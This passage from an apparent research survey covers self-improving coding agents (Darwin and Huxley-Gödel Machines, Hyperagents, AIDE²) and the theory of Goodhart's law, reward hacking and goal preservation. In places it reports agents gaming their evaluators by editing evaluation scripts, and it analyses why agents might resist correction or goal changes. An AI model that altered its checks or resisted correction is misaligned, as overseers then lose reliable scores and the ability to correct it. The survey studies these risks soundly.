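The DGM is one of a growing number of agents that modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, groups it with Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its tools during a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a more recent example. In SICA, an older system, the best agent so far does the editing, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Both SICA and the DGM thus use a high benchmark score as a sign that an agent will produce good offspring.

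In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured how well the number each system uses to choose parents correlates with the long-run success of those parents' descendants. For the DGM and SICA, on two benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44. Agents that program well therefore tend to have somewhat more successful descendants, but many strong agents have disappointing ones, and some of the best lineages start from mediocre agents.

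Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores a whole clade, which is a biologist's word for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It adds up the test results of everyone in the clade:

estimated potential = tasks passed in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

In an invented example, two agents have two offspring each, and every agent attempts ten tasks. Agent A passes 6, but its offspring pass only 3 and 2, so its clade scores 11/30, or 37%. Agent B passes 4, and its offspring pass 6 and 7, so its clade scores 17/30, or 57%. The DGM would favor A as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor B. In the same correlation test, the clade estimate reached 0.63 on one benchmark and 0.78 on the other.

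The system chooses a clade by Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible success rate for each clade at random and picks the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so the system sometimes picks it even when another clade has a higher recorded rate. As the budget runs down, the draws come closer to the recorded rates and the search concentrates on the clades with the best record.

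The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. The DGM and SICA test each new agent on a batch of tasks, so an agent that has failed nine tasks in a row keeps being tested. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after every test whether to create another agent or test an existing one, which saves computation. On SWE-bench, its best agent solved 56.7% of the tasks, while neither older system got above 53.3%, and it used 2.38 times less processor time. SICA is a weak comparison here because it ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. Wang and colleagues later took an agent that had evolved with a small model, GPT-5 mini, and ran it with the larger GPT-5 on a different set of tasks, SWE-bench Lite. It matched the best human-built agents whose results had been checked.

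The paper also proves that a search could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it knew the true long-run potential of every clade. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the search budget and that each rewrite uses one unit of it. A real search can only estimate a clade's potential from descendants that already exist, so the theorem motivates the method but guarantees nothing about its results.

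The result fits poorly with the DGM's central assumption. Programming and self-improvement overlap, but they are far from the same skill, even when both involve writing code.

### Making the improver editable

Outside programming, skill at a task is less closely related to skill at editing one's own code. An agent could get much better at writing poetry without getting any better at editing its own code. The DGM's prompt for finding weaknesses is also specific to coding ability, so someone has to rewrite it before the DGM can work on anything else.

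*Hyperagents* (March 2026), by the same lead researcher, removes the fixed prompt. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which proposes and makes changes. The meta agent can edit both the task agent and itself. Its initial instruction is only to modify any part of the code in a given folder, and it can look up past results and see how many iterations remain. People still fix the evaluator, the tasks, the language model, the budget and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents.

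On Polyglot, this more general system did about as well as the DGM. Its median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also had it learn, in a single run, both to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper and to write reward functions, the formulas that define what a simulated four-legged robot should learn. The table gives median scores on held-out tests.

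| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM with its original prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with a prompt rewritten by people for these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the starting agent's weakness, because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Part of the early gain came from learning the right one. The difference between hyperagents and the DGM with a rewritten prompt is not statistically significant on either task, so the editable improver mainly saved people the work of adapting the system by hand. Still, freezing the meta agent or removing the archive significantly reduced performance in ablations of five runs each.

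Zhang and colleagues then tested the ability to improve in isolation. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs, froze the meta agents, and gave each one 50 iterations to build a grader for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task new to it. They measured how much the best new grader gained over the agent it started from. The median gain was 0.0 for the original meta agent and for agents from the DGM with its rewritten prompt, and 0.630 for the experienced meta agents. Almost all of what carried over was skill at making changes, since transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100.

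Part of this skill was good record-keeping. The hyperagents wrote a tool to track scores across generations and a memory to store conclusions and plans. In one note, they recorded that a change had overcorrected, so that the agent now accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%. In a later note, they set out new rejection criteria to fix this.

This is the clearest evidence in these papers that a system can get better at improving. But the advantage of earlier experience shrank when the search ran for longer. When all the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, those with earlier experience scored 0.640 on the mathematics task and those starting from scratch scored 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

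### Selecting on scores that the agent cannot see

The DGM selects agents on the same tasks that guide its changes. AIDE², which Weco AI described in September 2026, uses different tasks for each. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied AIDE² to an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to score well on a dataset or speeding up an algorithm.

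AIDE² has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task by writing a program, checking its public score and trying again until a fixed sum of money runs out. It then hands in one program of its choice. AIDE² scores that program on private data that the agent never sees. The agent's grade is the average of these private scores over all tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) · [private score on task 1 + … + private score on task T]

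In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. The new version replaces the old one only if it gets a higher grade.

If agent A's program scores 0.90 on the public data and 0.70 on the private data, while agent B's scores 0.85 and 0.80, B wins. A's program relied on features of the public data that did not carry over to the private data. Among the rejected rewrites that received a grade, about a quarter had beaten the current best on public scores but lost on private ones. The fixed budget also prevents agents from raising their grades simply by spending more on every task.

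The main run started with a stripped-down version of Weco's agent and took eight days. AIDE² accepted seven of the 99 proposed rewrites, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. AIDE² accepted two rewrites in a second run and four in a third.

The agent in the outer loop reads the private scores, so after 99 comparisons they are no longer entirely private, and some rewrites may win by luck. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. They therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the search. The table shows averages with one standard error.

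| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent at step 47 | Best agent at step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research code), % | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

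Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on all four tests, though the later one did not always beat the earlier one. The final agent clearly beat the production agent on ALE-Bench, was slightly ahead on MLE-Bench and tied on FML-Bench. It also had a large lead in weather forecasting, but that result comes from three runs of a single task, and the production agent's results varied widely. Weather forecasting was the only subject unlike anything in the search, so results on more tasks outside the search's subjects would be useful.

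Much of the improvement came from changes in how the agent manages its search and its prompts. The starting agent always built on its best program. It also put its full history into every prompt, so some of its runs ended when the prompt grew too long for the model. The final agent switches among five approaches, such as cautious changes or aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different approach on the best program so far. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more money for further attempts.

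Other changes are harder to assess. One rule meant to guard against lucky scores never changed a choice in the held-out runs. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts of the final agent matter and which are leftovers. Another change fixed a scoring script that failed a whole task whenever one of its test cases failed. The repair was benign and fixed a real bug, but it means that the agent's code could affect how the held-out scoring ran. Some of the rise in the grade might come from that repair, although it would not explain the results on the four outside benchmarks. On a further set of tasks, the evolved agents also reward hacked less than the starting agent.

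A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With a budget of $20 per run on ALE-Bench, the final agent scored 1858 using Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model, while the starting agent scored 1796 using the much stronger Claude Fable 5. But on MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

### The ignition test

A rising curve of scores is the start of a runaway process only if each round of self-improvement adds more than the last. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on a scale without a ceiling, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, so the scores keep rising but the total gain never exceeds 20. If r is 1, progress is steady, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. The first gain is positive in all of these systems, and the experiments with frozen improvers suggest that a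 better improver helps, but neither result shows that r is above 1.

In the main AIDE² run, the production agent proposed all 99 rewrites. The research agent improved seven times, but no improved version took over proposing rewrites, so the run was not recursive under the strict definition in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. The gains also showed no sign of accelerating, since five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first half of the run.

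Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test to find out whether an improved agent is a better improver than the agent that produced it. They took the best research agent after 50 steps and ran the outer loop again from there. This agent did the rewriting in three runs, and the production agent did it in three others. Everything else was the same, and each run lasted 50 steps.

The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent as improver and 0.782 with the production agent. That difference is smaller than the noise in a single grade, and Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. The evolved agent's runs got close to their final level sooner, after roughly 20 steps on average instead of 40. Grades may be approaching a limit for these tasks and this model, since the original eight-day run ended at a similar grade, 0.778. If so, the speed of improvement would be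 more informative than the final grade. But three runs with each agent are too few to distinguish a real difference in speed from luck.

The result is also compatible with some progress. The evolved agent had not been selected for this job, yet it matched the production agent, which is a strong baseline. Srikanth and colleagues did not test the original stripped-down agent as the improver, so the test can't show whether the lineage had become better at making improvements since the run began.

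Any claim that these systems accelerate needs a positive result on a test of this kind, and none of them has one yet. A convincing test would need many more runs, with each run's final agent evaluated on outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues say this would be prohibitively expensive.

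## Theory: what selecting on an imperfect score does

Every system described so far, from Sander's packing loop to AIDE², uses a score to decide which candidates to keep. The damage from an imperfect score depends on how strongly the search selects and on what kind of error the score contains. Simple probability shows that some errors reduce the search's gains only slightly, while others can cancel them entirely.

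### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. The better-known wording, about a measure that becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the different failures that the law covers.

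- Regressional: a high score reflects luck as well as merit, so a search that keeps the top scorer also selects for error, as the Darwin Gödel Machine probably did on Polyglot.
- Extremal: selection pushes candidates into a region where the score no longer tracks the goal. A search that tests algorithms only on small problems may favour one that is hopeless on large ones.
- Causal: someone raises the score by a route that bypasses the goal, as when a coding agent edits the script that records its results.
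- Adversarial: another agent, with a goal of its own, takes advantage of the selection rule. If a language model that writes candidates had some aim of its own, it could write programs that pass the evaluator and also serve that aim.

The mechanisms often occur together. Any inexact score produces the regressional effect, but this is usually mild. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which draws on the same four categories, treats the extremal effect as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

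*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) describes a score with an extremal weakness. The researchers had language models design solvers for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a program must set each variable to true or false so that a long list of conditions holds. Large puzzles take a lot of computation, so one scoring formula used a solver's results on smaller puzzles to estimate how much computation it would need at 2,000 variables. This formula ranked one solver second out of 414 because its computation on small puzzles followed a neat curve, although nobody had tested it on more than 320 variables. A solver that had handled 1,810 variables came sixth. When the researchers combined 42 scoring formulas into one ranking, the solver untested beyond 320 variables fell to 172nd.

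Nobody knows how the untested solver would have done on large puzzles, so this shows a weakness in the score but doesn't prove that the solver would have failed. A flawed score can still guide a search very well. One run using the same formula produced the fastest solver in the study, although a second run with the same settings stalled early.

### The best of many noisy scores

The regressional effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each candidate's score U is its true value V plus an error X:

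U = V + X

Let V and X be independent standard normal variables, meaning each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A search draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

The variances of V and X add, so U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Since V and X have equal variance, each accounts on average for half of any given score, and the winner's true value averages only about 2.3.

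The winner's score is twice its true value, but the search still found a good candidate. An average candidate has a true value of 0, and a perfect evaluator would have found one worth 3.24. A second test with its own independent error would give the winner about 2.3 on average, so held-out evaluation would correct the exaggeration. More searching keeps raising the winner's true value, which averages about 3.4 with a million candidates, compared with a score of about 6.9. If all errors were like this, designers could search as hard as they liked, as long as they didn't take the winning score at face value.

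### The chance of meeting an exploit

Bugs in an evaluator produce a different kind of error. Most candidates get a fair score, and a few get an absurdly high one, as the oversized circles did. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 carries an exploit that beats every legitimate score. The chance that n independent candidates include at least one exploit is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that the exploit appears at least once is about 10% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. Once it appears, the search keeps it, because no legitimate candidate can score higher.

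The next table combines the two examples, assuming that a candidate with the exploit has a true value of 0, the same as an average candidate. All scores and values are averages over many searches.

| Candidates | Best legitimate score | True value of that candidate | Chance of an exploit | True value of the candidate kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
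| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 99% | 0.02 |

The last column peaks between 100 and 200 candidates and then falls sharply, while the winning score keeps rising. Someone who tracked only the score would see improvement and miss the fall. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites reinforcement learning experiments with the same pattern, in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly fell while the proxy kept rising.

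A larger search is more likely to find an exploit. If one candidate in 10,000 carried the exploit, a run of 150 programs, like ShinkaEvolve's on circle packing, would have about a 1.5% chance of including it. A run of 33,000, like ThetaEvolve's, would have about a 96% chance. Efficient searches are therefore less likely to find exploits, but only if their candidates are no more likely to contain one. A stronger language model might need fewer samples to find a good packing and also fewer to find a bug.

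### How inheritance spreads an exploit

When candidates are drawn independently, the exploit stays at one candidate in 1,000 however often the search selects it. In evolutionary search that share can change, because the search makes new candidates from those it selected earlier. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this case but leave it out of their basic model.

In a hypothetical example, a search replaces its whole population each generation. Candidates with a particular exploit are five times as likely to become parents as those without it, and nine in ten of their offspring inherit it. If one candidate in 1,000 has the exploit at the start, the share rises to about 0.4%, 2%, 8%, 28% and 59% over the next five generations. The exploit spreads even if no other candidate discovers it independently. Offspring that lose it by mutation score worse, so they leave fewer descendants.

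ShinkaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both reduce a parent's selection weight as it gains offspring, which slows the spread from any one candidate. But a child that inherits a top-scoring exploit starts with the same score and no offspring, so it gets nearly the full weight.

An archive also makes an exploit harder to remove. If designers discover a bug in the evaluator after many generations, fixing it and deleting the current champion won't be enough, because the archive may contain hundreds of the champion's relatives with inflated scores. The search will keep breeding from them until someone rescores them.

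Inheritance also makes the percentages for independent candidates only a rough guide to a real search. A lineage can approach an exploit in small steps, for example by letting circles overlap a little more each time, and find it much sooner than random draws would. If the exploit requires code unlike anything in the archive, the search may take much longer to find it.

### When the error has a heavy tail

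The cases of the noisy score and the rare exploit lead to opposite advice about how hard to search because their errors have different tails, meaning that large errors become rare at different rates.

The normal distribution has a light tail. A standard normal variable exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws, but exceeds 8 only about once in 1.6 quadrillion. For a heavy-tailed variable, doubling the threshold might make a draw above it only eight times as rare. When true value and error are both normal, a very high score usually requires both a high true value and a large error. If the true value is normal but the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from an enormous error on a candidate with an ordinary true value.

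Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose the search keeps only candidates with a score of at least t. If V and X are independent, V has a finite average, and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then as t grows without limit,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

The left side is the average true value of the candidates that pass the threshold, and the right side is the average over all candidates. In the limit, the search gains nothing in true value, however high the scores. Conversely, they proved that if the error is independent, its tail falls off faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value of the candidates that pass grows without limit.

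The theorem assumes infinitely strong selection, so it doesn't show how much selection it takes to cause problems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1, with several kinds of error in the score. With exponentially distributed errors, the true value rises to a plateau as selection gets stronger, after which further selection neither helps nor hurts. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, and the true value first rises and then drops back to the average of unselected candidates.

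They also give a rough rule for the power-law case. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, selecting much more narrowly than the top half can backfire. Safely selecting about the top 14% requires a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% requires about 0.99995. Evolutionary searches often build on far fewer than 1% of candidates, so if errors are heavy-tailed, a high correlation among ordinary candidates is weak evidence that selection is safe.

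In all of these results, the error is independent of the true value, and at worst selection achieves nothing. Without independence, selection can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, yet the true value of the selected candidates falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. This happens because the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors and so dominate the highest scores.

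Selection can fail even when errors are light-tailed, if they depend on the candidate's true value. Kwa and colleagues imagine an evaluator that scores outstanding and terrible candidates exactly but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on mediocre ones. Nearly all the candidates that pass a very high threshold are then mediocre ones with large positive errors. This seems a realistic worry for an evaluator that is more reliable on some kinds of candidate than on others.

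There is little evidence about how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues used reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a piece of text, to score tens of thousands of random or generated texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Yet earlier work by Gao and others had found that optimizing hard against small reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, whereas their theorems about selection assume the two are independent.

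Program evaluators may be worse, since a single bug can produce a score that no legitimate program could reach. Capping the score rules out a heavy tail in the mathematical sense, but it doesn't remove the rare exploit. If the best legitimate program passes half the tests, a program that fakes a 100% pass rate will still be selected over it.

### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

Designers might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but never points the wrong way. Skalse and colleagues asked when such a proxy exists. They worked in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. By their definition, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

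J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

So moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. It may give the same score to policies whose true rewards differ, but it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2 points. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with no option in between. This proxy ignores the kitchen but never ranks a worse result above a better one.

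This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic and earns 1 point on both measures. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. It earns 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 in true value, so the proxy ranks it below the first policy even though it is better.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Both rewards are weighted sums of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so each has one direction of steepest increase. If the two directions differ, some small change in these frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only near-optimal policies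 doesn't help, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a reward that depends only on what happens at each step, and policies that depend only on the current situation. The result is much more favorable for a finite list of policies, where some useful unhackable proxy always exists. A search over programs tests a finite list, so this version may be closer to evolutionary search. But the proof doesn't show designers how to find the proxy unless they already know a lot about the true reward.

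The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Under it, a proxy is hackable if some policy with a low proxy score would do enormous good, even if no search would ever find that policy. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test. It considers a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and calls the proxy hackable if fully optimizing it gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. The noisy score above would be hackable under the strict definition, because some candidates with higher scores have lower true values. With an average candidate as the baseline, the new test would call the score not hackable, because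 the winner is worth 2.3 and the average candidate 0. This test seems closer to what most people worry about, but its result depends on the choice of base policy.

### How far the theory reaches

These results show that exploitation is possible and what makes it likely, but not how often real evaluators fail. That depends on how many exploitable bugs an evaluator has and how easily the search produces candidates that use them. The rate of one in 1,000 was an assumption. Testing can put an upper limit on the true rate. If 3,000 independent candidates included no exploit, we could be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. But the candidates in an evolutionary search are not independent, and an evaluator that changes during the search may introduce new bugs.

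Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pan and others wrote proxy rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Reward hacking therefore occurs in experiments as well as in theory, but these proxies were written to study hacking, so they are not a sample of the evaluators that engineers use.

The argument is weakest when the evaluator is an exact checker. If the designers really want a larger sum of radii, and the checker computes that sum correctly and rejects every invalid packing, the error X is zero. The score then equals the true value, even after a search through a billion candidates. This is a good reason to worry less about search in mathematics than about search for a helpful assistant or a safe driver.

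Still, a checker is exact only about what it checks. A program can pass a test suite by memorising the answers, even if the suite checks every case correctly. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid even if someone typed in the wrong theorem. Checkers also have bugs, and AlphaEvolve's programs have exploited flawed ones. An exact checker also offers little protection if the system can edit it. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra saw agents cheat by modifying the evaluation scripts.

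A varied archive can make exploitation either more or less damaging. Suppose a grid like that of MAP-Elites has 100 occupied cells, and a design that exploits a bug in the evaluator takes over one of them. If the algorithm picks parents evenly, only about one new candidate in 100 will descend from that design at first. The other 99 designs survive, so designers who catch the bug early can fix the evaluator and continue from those. In a loop that keeps only the best-scoring design, the exploiting design would become the ancestor of every later candidate.

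But a search that rewards variety also tries more unusual programs, which are the most likely to reach untested parts of the evaluator. The closest formal result is a remark by Skalse and colleagues that a less varied finite set of policies leaves more room for a proxy that simplifies the true reward without reversing any ranking. An archive built for variety therefore makes such a proxy harder to find, and it gives an exploit more cells to spread into.

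## Theory: whether a self-modifying system keeps its goal

The results on imperfect scores assume that the goal stays the same while the search runs, but a system that can rewrite itself might also change the goal. Most theory about this concerns idealised agents that have a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number, and choose whatever they expect to give the highest total. Under strict conditions, such an agent provably keeps its goal. An evolved agent may have no utility function, so only part of the theory applies to it.

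### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine runs two programs in parallel. One interacts with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. The other searches for a proof that some rewrite of the machine's code would be useful, and the rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. These describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards and costs of its actions, whatever the designers know about its environment, and the utility function.

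The machine makes a rewrite only after proving that

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of keeping the current code and searching on

Suppose that switching now is worth 70. If further search has an even chance of finding a rewrite worth 90 and otherwise yields 40, continuing to search has an expected value of 65, so switching is better. If the later rewrite were worth 110, the expected value of continuing would be 75, and the machine could not validly prove that it should switch now.

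The right-hand side includes every rewrite the searcher might find later, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement that would rule out a larger one. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for an alternative. The proof also covers later rewrites, because the value of the new code includes the value of any changes it will make to itself.

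This guarantee depends on the axioms and the utility function. Axioms can be consistent and still describe the world wrongly, so the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The machine may replace its utility function only if the replacement is provably better by the old one, which protects a bad utility function as well as a good one. The machine could also keep its goal but lose its ability to think. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

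Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a machine that rewrites itself only after proving the change useful must pass up some good rewrites, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine must also find each proof within its time and memory. Schmidhuber answers that humans can't do much either where no proof exists. This is unconvincing, because engineers routinely adopt improvements they have tested but not proved.

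The easiest cases are local changes, such as making a subroutine twice as fast without altering its output. For a coding agent, the axioms would have to be enough to predict how a language model with billions of weights responds to a new prompt, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead of proofs.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

The Gödel machine keeps its goal because its designer built in a rule about proofs. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to preserve their goals unless designers explicitly counteract this tendency, one of several he called "drives".

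If an agent whose goal is to win chess games changed its goal to collecting stamps, its future self would collect many stamps and win few games. The agent has to decide whether to make this change while it still wants to win games, so it would avoid the change and might try to stop anyone else from making it. It doesn't need any special attachment to its goal to act this way, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent's future self still pursues it.

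*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by Bill Hibbard, describes an agent that modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases expected value, as measured by its current utility function, and proves that the agent never chooses to change that function.

### Three ways to value the future

The argument assumes that the agent foresees the effects of changing its goal and judges those effects by its current goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when either assumption fails. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

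To illustrate this choice with invented numbers, suppose the discount factor, γ, is 0.9, so each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it. A reward of 1 on every move, the most the agent can get, is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With its present function, the agent would play well and average 0.6 per move, which is worth 6. After the swap, every move would earn 1, so the agent would play carelessly. Careless play is worth 10 by the new function, but only 1 by the present function, which gives it 0.1 per move.

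| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Behaviour it expects after a swap | Value of keeping | Value of swapping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | makes no difference | 6 | 10 | swaps |
| Ignorant | its present one | good play, as now | 6 | 6 | may do either |
| Realistic | its present one | careless play | 6 | 1 | keeps |

The hedonistic agent swaps its utility function because it judges future outcomes by whatever function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses the right standard but doesn't realise that changing itself will change how it plays. It is therefore indifferent to swapping and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that a swap would make it play carelessly, judges that result by its present function, and doesn't swap.

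Everitt and colleagues proved a general theorem for each agent. For the realistic agent, if the initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will perform equally well as measured by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard had to assume that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, but the new theorem holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

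The theorem requires an agent that maximises perfectly and knows what each modification would do. Even then, it guarantees only that the agent keeps its utility function. A realistic chess agent might leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program so that it reports wins. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can create the hedonistic incentive, because the agent maximises reward as it arrives.

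A realistic agent is also dangerous if its designers chose the wrong goal, because it will resist correction. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people want, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. If they made it occasionally try random moves to explore, it may remove that feature, since random moves usually lower expected utility.

### How small errors can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed the assumption of perfect maximisation. Their agent's first choice, which includes the choice of its successor, may be worth up to ε less than the best one. They proved that by step t, the agent's expected future value can fall short by as much as

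min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most the agent can lose. The first term grows with t because of discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ at the start, so an agent with a tolerance of ε can overlook a loss at step t as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, or 1% of the maximum value of 10, the worst case grows as follows.

| Step | Largest possible loss of future value |
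|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.3 |
| 21 | 0.8 |
| 31 | 2.4 |
| 41 | 6.8 |
| 45 | 10 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes close to this limit, using a chain of policies that each hand over to the next. With these numbers, the agent earns the full reward for 44 steps and none after that. Measured from the first step, this reduces the discounted return by 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance of 0.1. An agent that discounts the future less deteriorates more slowly. If γ is 0.99 and the tolerance is again 1% of the maximum, the collapse can come after about 460 steps.

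The comparison with an agent that can't modify itself depends on how Tětek and colleagues define the error. They assume that such an agent stays within ε of the best choice at every step. A self-modifying agent has to do so only at the start, because its successors make the later choices.

Other imperfections do not compound in this way. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that maximise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, hold inaccurate beliefs or are too impatient. Such an agent can lose value, but its worst-case loss does not grow over time, because it never picks a successor that looks worse by its own standards. For example, if its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and its discount factor is 0.9, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs.

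These are worst cases, which assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that no human operator steps in. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. An operator who cared only about discounted value would have lost just 0.1. But designers often use discounting because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, and they would still care if the system became useless at step 45.

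### Trusting a successor

Agents that rely on proof face a further problem when handing over to a more capable successor. An agent can't check all of the successor's decisions in advance, because if it could work them all out itself, it would have little need for the successor. It therefore needs a general reason to trust those decisions. If the successor acts only after proving that an action is safe, the agent has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent has to establish that everything it can prove is true.

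Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that no consistent proof system can accept that everything it can prove is true. To see why, pick any claim, such as "the bridge is safe", and let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then the bridge is safe." Logicians can construct self-referential sentences like this. Now suppose that the system does accept that everything it can prove is true.

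1. Imagine that S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S has one.
2. From S, together with the fact that S has a proof, the system can prove that the bridge is safe.
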